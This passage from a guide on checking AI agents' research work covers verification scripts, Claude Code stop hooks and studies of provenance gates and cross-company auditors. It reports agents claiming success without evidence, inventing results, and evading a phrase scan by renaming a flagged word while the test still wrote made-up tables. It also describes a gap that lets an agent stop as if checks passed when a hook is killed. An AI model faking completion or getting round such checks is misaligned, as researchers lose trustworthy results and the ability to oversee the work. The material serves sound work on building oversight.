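Injecting a rise doesn't detect the wrong offset, because the offset is present both before and after the rise and cancels out. The same test would detect a wrong multiplier.

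For the comparison, the group can use the 11 trial files whose answers it calculated by hand. It picks three readings from each, including some near both ends of the calibrated range, and lists the 33 expected values in `known_values.csv`. This program compares them with the finished results:

```python
import csv, sys
from pathlib import Path

out = Path(sys.argv[1])
tolerance = 0.1  # degrees Celsius
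known = list(csv.DictReader(open("known_values.csv")))
errors = []
for k in known:
    lines = (out / k["file"]).read_text().splitlines()
    value = float(lines[int(k["reading"]) + 1].split(",")[-1])
    difference = value - float(k["expected"])
    if not abs(difference) <= tolerance:
        errors.append(f'{k["file"]}, reading {k["reading"]}: {difference:+.2f}')

print(*errors, f"{len(known)} compared, {len(errors)} wrong", sep="\n")
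sys.exit(1 if errors or len(known) != 33 else 0)
```

The program assumes that the temperature is in the last column. It returns 1 if the list doesn't contain exactly 33 values, because an empty list would otherwise pass. It uses the condition `not abs(difference) <= tolerance` instead of the more natural `abs(difference) > tolerance` because the first also catches results that are "not a number". In Python, both `<=` and `>` are false when they compare such a value with a number, so the second condition would let it through.

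The tolerance is the sensor's stated precision, here 0.1 °C. With a tolerance of 1 °C, the reversed offset would pass. A relative tolerance, such as 1% of the reading, would not work because it becomes almost zero near 0 °C.

The group should run this program on the trial results and again on the final results. The second run takes only seconds, and it can catch errors that the agent introduced by editing the script after the trial. It can't check the results for a type of sensor that is missing from the trial files.

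The 33 values also depend on the calibration formula and table. If the table lists 0.47 °C for a sensor whose true offset is 0.74 °C, the script and the hand calculation will give the same wrong temperature. To find that error, the group needs an independent measurement, such as readings from a reference station next to the sensor.

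## Checks the agent cannot skip: automatic gates, provenance and independent review

The sensor group now has one program that accounts for all 1,200 files and another that compares 33 readings with known values. Neither helps if the agent doesn't run it or edits the script afterwards. The group can tell the agent in writing to run both, or it can set up a gate, an automatic check that holds back the result until both programs return zero.

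### Why a written instruction is weaker than a gate

An agent can recognise a problem and still not act on it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents with a source that kept returning useless results. The agents called the results useless 97–100% of the time, but most of them rarely stopped for that reason. A stopping rule in the prompt worked only partly at best. The agents stopped in line with the evidence only when the harness made them answer after five useless results in a row, which raised every model's success rate.

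That experiment concerns agents that carry on too long, whereas a false confirmation usually comes from an agent that stops too soon. The weakness still looks similar, and it fits Fei and colleagues' finding that agents often identify a critical flaw but leave their conclusion unchanged. Compaction can also delete the instruction.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* distinguishes four layers of control: written instructions, permission rules, sandboxing and isolation by the operating system. Only the written instructions are advisory, so the group also made its raw data read-only.

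### Judges that read the conversation and programs that read the evidence

One way to decide whether a job is finished is to have a second language model read the conversation. Claude Code's goal evaluator does this to decide whether the agent has reached a goal the user set, but it doesn't run commands or read files. If the agent writes that all 1,200 files passed the check when 400 of them are stale, and nothing in the conversation contradicts this, the evaluator can't detect the error. The group can test its own evaluator by having the agent claim that a check passed when the agent never ran it.

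The alternative is a program that checks the evidence. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, calls one such method evidence-carrying termination. The agent has to submit a certificate that lists each required answer, the logged tool results behind it, and the operation that turns those results into the answer, such as a sum or a difference. An ordinary program then checks four things:

1. The certificate belongs to this task and matches the current log.
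2. Every required answer is present.
3. Each cited result exists, comes from a successful call and covers the right items and dates.
4. Repeating the operation on the cited results gives the same answer, within a set tolerance.

If any check fails, the program returns the work to the agent with the reason. In the sensor job, this would have caught the incomplete average correction of 0.43 °C if the group had required the average to cover every accepted file, because the certificate would have cited only the first 100.

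Liu first tried the program on 36 small artificial data tasks. Each task had one correct version and eight versions with planted faults, such as a missing answer or an error message inside a call that had technically succeeded. The program accepted all 36 correct versions and none of the 288 faulty ones. A language model that read the full record accepted 56 faulty versions and held back 18 correct ones.

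In a second test, agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash started from unfinished work and could continue it. With the certificate check, none of 66 runs ended with an unsupported answer, compared with 40 of 66 under a conventional stopping controller and 18 of 66 with the language-model judge. Per run, the check took about one more turn than the controller and cost about a quarter of a US cent more.

The program's perfect scores are limited evidence of how it would perform on real jobs, because Liu designed most of the faults to match its checks, and real jobs also contain faults that nobody anticipated. Still, the results support using a program wherever the condition is exact, since the language model, given the same evidence, both missed faults and reported faults that weren't there.

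### Hooks in Claude Code

Claude Code users can build such a gate with hooks. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work and can be a shell command, a web request, a call to an external tool, a prompt to a language model or a subagent. A shell command is best for checking files because it gives the same result each time.

| Event | When the hook runs | Use in the sensor job |
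|---|---|---|
| `PreToolUse` | Before a command or other tool call | Block commands that write to the raw data |
| `PostToolUse` | After a tool call succeeds | Return the results of the file check to the agent |
| `Stop` | When the agent tries to stop | Keep it working until the checks pass |

In one example from Anthropic, a hook inspects each command before it runs and denies any that contain `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders. If a hook returns zero and prints nothing, the command still goes through the normal permission check.

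Exit codes have an unusual meaning here. *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, an independent guide, warns that exit code 1 blocks nothing, although most programs use it to signal failure. A hook has to return 2 to block. The group's two checking programs return 1 when they find a problem, so they need a short wrapper:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
# Claude Code runs this when the agent tries to stop.
run=/data/cal/runs/cal-07
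[ -s "$run/FAILED" ] && exit 0
cd /checks || exit 2
if python check_files.py "$run" "# run=cal-07 table=3f9a61c2" >&2 &&
   python compare_known.py "$run" >&2
then
  exit 0
fi
echo "Fix these problems, or write the reason to $run/FAILED." >&2
exit 2
```

The folder `/checks` contains both programs, the manifest and the known values, and the agent can't write to it. The file `FAILED` lets the agent declare a failure and stop. The job file should delete any old `FAILED` file when a new run starts. The group should switch the hook on only after the Slurm job has ended, or the hook will keep sending the agent back while the job is running.

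Anthropic describes the `PostToolUse` hook as running after a tool completes successfully, so a check attached to it won't run after a failed command. The hook also runs too late to prevent the tool's action. According to the independent *Hook Stdout Schema Reference*, exit code 2 at that point only returns an error message to the model.

According to the same guide, Claude Code doesn't block when a signal kills the hook. If the wrapper dies, the agent can therefore stop as if the checks had passed. Newer versions have a setting, `onFailure`, that can block the action instead. The group should test this by deliberately killing the hook.

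A hook like this one also tests only the files, so the agent's report needs a separate check.

### Which numbers may enter a report

Zhou's X-ray pipeline, auto_research, has a gate for reported numbers. Agents that analyse data or search the literature can finish a task only by submitting a report to a program called a validator. The validator admits a number only if one of these conditions holds:

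- The number appears in the cited output of a tool from the pipeline's toolkit.
- The number appears in the researcher's request.
- The report gives the number's location in a cited paper.

Terminal output doesn't count, and neither do failed calls, runs on synthetic data, or files and web pages that an agent has read. The validator also checks that each cited output still matches its recorded hash. It doesn't look up the numbers in cited papers, because text extracted from PDFs is unreliable.

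In one run, an agent calculated two missing quantities in a terminal session. The lead agent left them out because the calculation had not subtracted the background, and the final report listed both as not measured. The validator's rule would also have excluded them.

Zhou stresses that provenance shows where a number came from, not whether it is correct. A defective tool produces wrong numbers with perfect provenance. The validator also checks only that a number appears somewhere in the cited output, so a report could present the largest correction as the average and still pass.

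The difference showed when the pipeline reproduced published measurements of Cygnus X-1, a black hole system. All 14 quantities agreed with the published values to within three standard deviations, but the ten that describe the degree of polarisation were all too low. The pipeline reported this pattern but did not find the cause. A related project traced the pattern to how the analysis weighted individual X-ray detections.

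### Seven automatic checks and a reviewer

The rule for numbers relies on the toolkit, so auto_research checks every new tool before an analysis can use it:

1. Each test gives the same pass or fail outcome twice, and a scientific tool has a test that compares two runs on real data.
2. The new or changed tests pass, and there is at least one.
3. The text contains none of 35 phrases that often accompany invented results, such as "dummy data" or "for now".
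4. The code has no placeholder functions, and the change adds no binary data. Random-number generators and fixed arrays go to the reviewer for inspection.
5. Python can parse the changed files.
6. The tool has a description and a test file, and the changes are in permitted folders.
7. When the tests call the tool, its figures exist, the pipeline records its output files, and the numbers it returns appear in the recorded output.

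A model from a different provider then reviews the code. It keeps no memory of earlier submissions, because a claim of previous approval can sway a reviewer. By default, the coding agent has five attempts to pass both the automatic checks and the review. A person later decides whether to add the tool to the trusted version of the toolkit.

Zhou tested this process with 65 planted defects and 69 changes that had no planted defect.

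| Type of defect | Planted | Stopped by automatic checks | Stopped by reviewer | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values, with a banned phrase | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented values, without a banned phrase | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong result that a test exposes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden limits, such as an unjustified constant | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
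| Missing test file or description | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Defects designed to evade the automatic checks | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |

The automatic checks let 47 defects through, including every wrong result that the tests didn't cover. The reviewer stopped all but one of the 47. In a separate run without the reviewer, 46 defects got through. When Zhou switched off the phrase scan instead, the reviewer caught everything that the scan would have stopped. The reviewer also rejected the one defect it had accepted before, so its verdicts aren't fully consistent.

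The reviewer also rejected 40 of the 69 defect-free changes (58%), mostly because it judged their tests incomplete. Many of these objections identified real weaknesses in the tests or code. Zhou tried eight models as reviewers, which caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 remaining defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the defect-free changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most defect-free changes.

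At these rates, a rejection is weak evidence of a serious defect. If 10 of every 100 submissions had a serious defect, the reviewer would reject about 10 bad submissions and 52 good ones, so only about one rejection in six would involve a serious defect. The reviewer should therefore give a specific reason that a person or a test can confirm.

Some of the reviewer's reasons in real sessions were very good. In one run, it rejected all five versions of a tool for faults that included reusing stale output files. The coding session then ended in a declared failure, and the pipeline recovered only 8 of the 14 Cygnus X-1 quantities. The reviewer also found a tool that could return an invalid row as successful after an interrupted write. Another tool, for plotting, treated a missing input file as an empty one and reported success. Tests that start with complete inputs and an empty folder would probably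 miss all three of these faults.

The phrase scan was less useful. Across 386 submissions, it accounted for 52 of the 68 automatic rejections, some of them false alarms. In one case, it flagged the word "synthetic" in a test that wrote made-up tables. The coding agent changed the word, but the test still wrote the tables.

Zhou also had the pipeline write one tool repeatedly, using different coding models but the same lead agent and reviewer. The costs below include the coding model, lead agent and reviewer.

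| Coding model | Trials with an accepted tool | Median cost per trial | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 of 5 | $6.50 | 52 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 of 5 | $10.80 | 43 minutes |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 of 5 | $16.00 | 90 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 of 10 | $82.00 | 116 minutes |

DeepSeek cost only $0.68 in a typical trial, so most of the $6.50 went to the lead agent and the reviewer. With Claude Sonnet 5, the coding model accounted for 89% of the cost. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DeepSeek made narrower changes to the toolkit.

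These checks apply only to new tools. A person found an error in older, human-written code that had dropped one of the telescope's three detectors from the analysis.

### Approving the evidence before the run

In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) presents EviBound, a system for machine-learning experiments that adds a gate before the run. Three agents must approve a list of the evidence the run will produce, including a run identifier, output files and measurements, and they reject placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, a program queries MLflow, an experiment-logging tool, to confirm that the run exists and has the status "FINISHED", the files are present, and any required measurements are within range.

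Chen ran eight tasks once under each of three conditions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model. With prompts alone, the agent claimed success on all eight without verifiable evidence. Chen reports a false-claim rate of 25% with only the second gate and zero with both. The full system took 26 minutes, compared with 24 for prompts alone.

The paper's details don't support this neat progression. The condition with prompts alone made logging to MLflow optional, so an agent could do the work and still fail the test. The 25% consists of two tasks that the second gate caught and blocked, so it let through no false claims in this experiment. The results tables are also inconsistent about whether five or six tasks passed in that condition.

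The first gate can still save time. In one task, the agent promised eight measurements but the training code recorded only five. The first gate found this mismatch before the run, while the second found it only afterwards. But the first gate also blocked a task because of placeholder values, and according to one table, the same task passed when only the second gate was active. Eight tasks with one run each are too few to show which effect matters more.

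### Auditors from another company

A reviewer based on the same model as the coding agent may share its blind spots. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) therefore requires the auditor to use a model from a different company, although it describes shared blind spots as a conjecture. The auditor checks each new piece of work against a written rulebook. Scripted checks run first, and no model can overrule a failed check. The auditor can block work only by citing a rule, and after three unsuccessful rounds the dispute goes to a person. Neither agent can write to the other's records, and the auditor doesn't see the coding agent's prompts or reasoning.

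A variant of the system ran on a computational chemistry project, with Codex auditing a Claude-based agent. Over 21 audits, Codex reported 23 distinct problems, and later audits confirmed that 20 were fixed. The first audit blocked the work because file hashes did not match the manifest. A typical audit took six minutes, a small delay for calculations that run for hours. The project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these problems the researchers would have found without the audits.

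Dong and Chen also planted 43 defects in 20 of 30 artificial pieces of work. The scripts found 17 defects, a Claude-based auditor found 38, and GPT-5.1 found 37 or 41, depending on how strictly they scored its answers. However, GPT-5.1 blocked all 30 pieces, including the ten clean ones, so its verdicts could not be used to tell clean work from defective work.

The main reason seems to have been an ambiguous rule. It required a unit and a source for "each numeric entry", but the clean files had no source for some technical values. Claude did not flag the missing sources, but GPT-5.1 did. The wording of a rule can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. Dong and Chen ran each auditor only once, and the answer key was public throughout the trial, so they treat the results as exploratory.

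Checking whether two energies agree after a unit conversion belongs in a script. An auditor given this check quoted the correct conversion factor but made arithmetic errors of up to 0.0018 electronvolts, about 20 times the 0.000088 electronvolt difference it was judging. A four-line script did the comparison correctly every time.

The next table compares the two kinds of error that a gate can make. The tests differ too much for a ranking.

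| Gate | Bad work accepted | Good work held back |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-carrying termination, second test | 0 of 66 runs | 0 of 66 runs |
| EviBound, both gates | 0 of 8 tasks | 1 of 8 tasks |
| CrossAudit, scripts alone | 5 of 20 pieces | 0 of 10 pieces |
| CrossAudit, Claude auditor | 0 of 20 pieces | 0 of 10 pieces |
| CrossAudit, GPT-5.1 auditor | 0 of 20 pieces | 10 of 10 pieces |
| auto_research, all checks and reviewer | 1 of 65 defects | 40 of 69 changes |

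None of these tests isolates the benefit of using another company's model. In Zhou's trials, the reviewer came from the same company as GPT-5.6 Terra and still rejected an average of 2.8 of its submissions per trial, at least as many as for any other coding model. The coder-tester experiment described earlier paired models from different companies but did not compare them with same-company pairs. Scripts and known answers are still safer where they are available.

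### Brieflow-auto: an established pipeline with fixed checks

A laboratory with a reliable analysis pipeline can let an agent run the pipeline but not rewrite it. Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues did this with Brieflow, a Snakemake pipeline for microscope images from optical pooled screens (*Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis*, 2026). In these screens, researchers alter many genes across a mixed population of cells, photograph the cells, and read a barcode in each one to identify its altered gene. The analysis takes several days and involves terabytes of images.

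Their harness, Brieflow-auto, runs as a Claude Code plugin. The researcher describes the experiment and approves the settings, and each of the pipeline's seven modules then goes through four steps:

1. The agent chooses settings within permitted ranges and tries them on sample images.
2. A script rejects settings that would make the pipeline fail.
3. A monitor runs the module. It can fix a few known problems, for example by raising the memory limit and resuming the job, but stops at any other failure.
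4. Another script compares quality measurements with fixed thresholds.

The agent can't change the thresholds or the pipeline's code during a run. In the developers' experience, runs failed mainly because the agent lost track of the run's state, so scripts determine whether a module is complete and whether a job may resume. The harness records the source of every setting and whether important decisions were made automatically, by the agent or by the researcher.

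Di Bernardo and colleagues used the harness to repeat five analyses that people had done by hand. It produced between 3.8% and 39.2% more cells with a confident match to a single gene. The share of cells entering the next stage that had such a match rose in four screens and fell slightly in the fifth, from 52.8% to 51.3%.

This comparison measures yield, and some of the extra matches could be wrong. The study had no cells with independently known identities to check them against. The agent also tried many combinations of settings on several image tiles at once, so the gain may come from the more thorough search rather than the checks. A control in which a person ran the same search would help separate the two. The developers also did not measure how much time researchers saved. For two screens, they recorded that the researcher answered six and nine questions, out of 212 settings to resolve.

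A sixth screen gives better evidence for the checks. It used a microscope and an experimental design that Brieflow didn't support, and the developers list 11 groups of changes that it required. Six of the problems behind these changes caused no error message. In one case, an audit of the quality measurements found that the program had reported totals for whole columns of a sample plate as if they belonged to single wells.

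### What researchers disclose and what checking costs

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that can run research tasks, mainly in computing and AI. The code was public for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%. Without an execution trace, a reader can run the code again but can't see whether the original agent skipped a step or invented a result.

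These figures describe what developers publish, not how carefully scientists check an agent's work in private. A laboratory may keep complete records without releasing them, or release code that nobody has rerun. The studies of individual systems don't settle this either. Zhou has not measured how much effort it takes a person to verify a tool, and CrossAudit's records don't include the time people spent on repairs.

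A laboratory can still make a rough estimate for its own job. A check is worth its cost if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r*

Here *p* is the chance of a serious fault, *d* the chance that the check catches it, and *L* the loss if it doesn't. On the other side, *c* is the cost of the check, *f* the chance of a false alarm, and *r* the cost of dealing with one.

Suppose the sensor job has a 5% chance of a serious fault, and the group considers a reviewer like Zhou's, with *d* = 98% and *f* = 58%. If a fault would waste eight hours and a false alarm takes 20 minutes to resolve, the review is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 12 minutes of someone's time. If the fault would reach a published paper and take 200 hours to correct, the limit rises to more than nine hours. The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion that publication justifies much more checking doesn't depend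 on their exact values.

| Check | Likely effort | Small internal job | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| File check and known values | A few hours to prepare, seconds to run | Yes | Yes, repeated on the final files |
| Hook that runs the checks before the agent stops | Under an hour | For unattended runs | Yes |
| Source for each reported number | Minutes per number by hand | For numbers that affect a decision | For every number |
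| Code review by another model | Model fees and time for false alarms | If others will reuse the script | Yes, with a person deciding disputes |
| Independent calculation or measurement | Hours to days | Only if the first checks raise doubts | For the main result |
| Session record, code version and seeds | Mostly storage | Keep them | Release them where privacy permits |

The effort figures are estimates for a job like the sensor recalibration. For a small job, the first row gives the most benefit for the effort, since the group can reuse both programs for every later run. The third row takes less effort if a program writes all the summary figures to one file and the report uses only numbers from that file.

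Before the paper is published, someone other than the person who ran the job should rerun it in an empty folder from the released code and raw data, then compare the results with those in the paper. For 1,200 files, this takes about ten hours of computing but little human attention. It would reveal stale files and undocumented manual changes, but not errors in the script.
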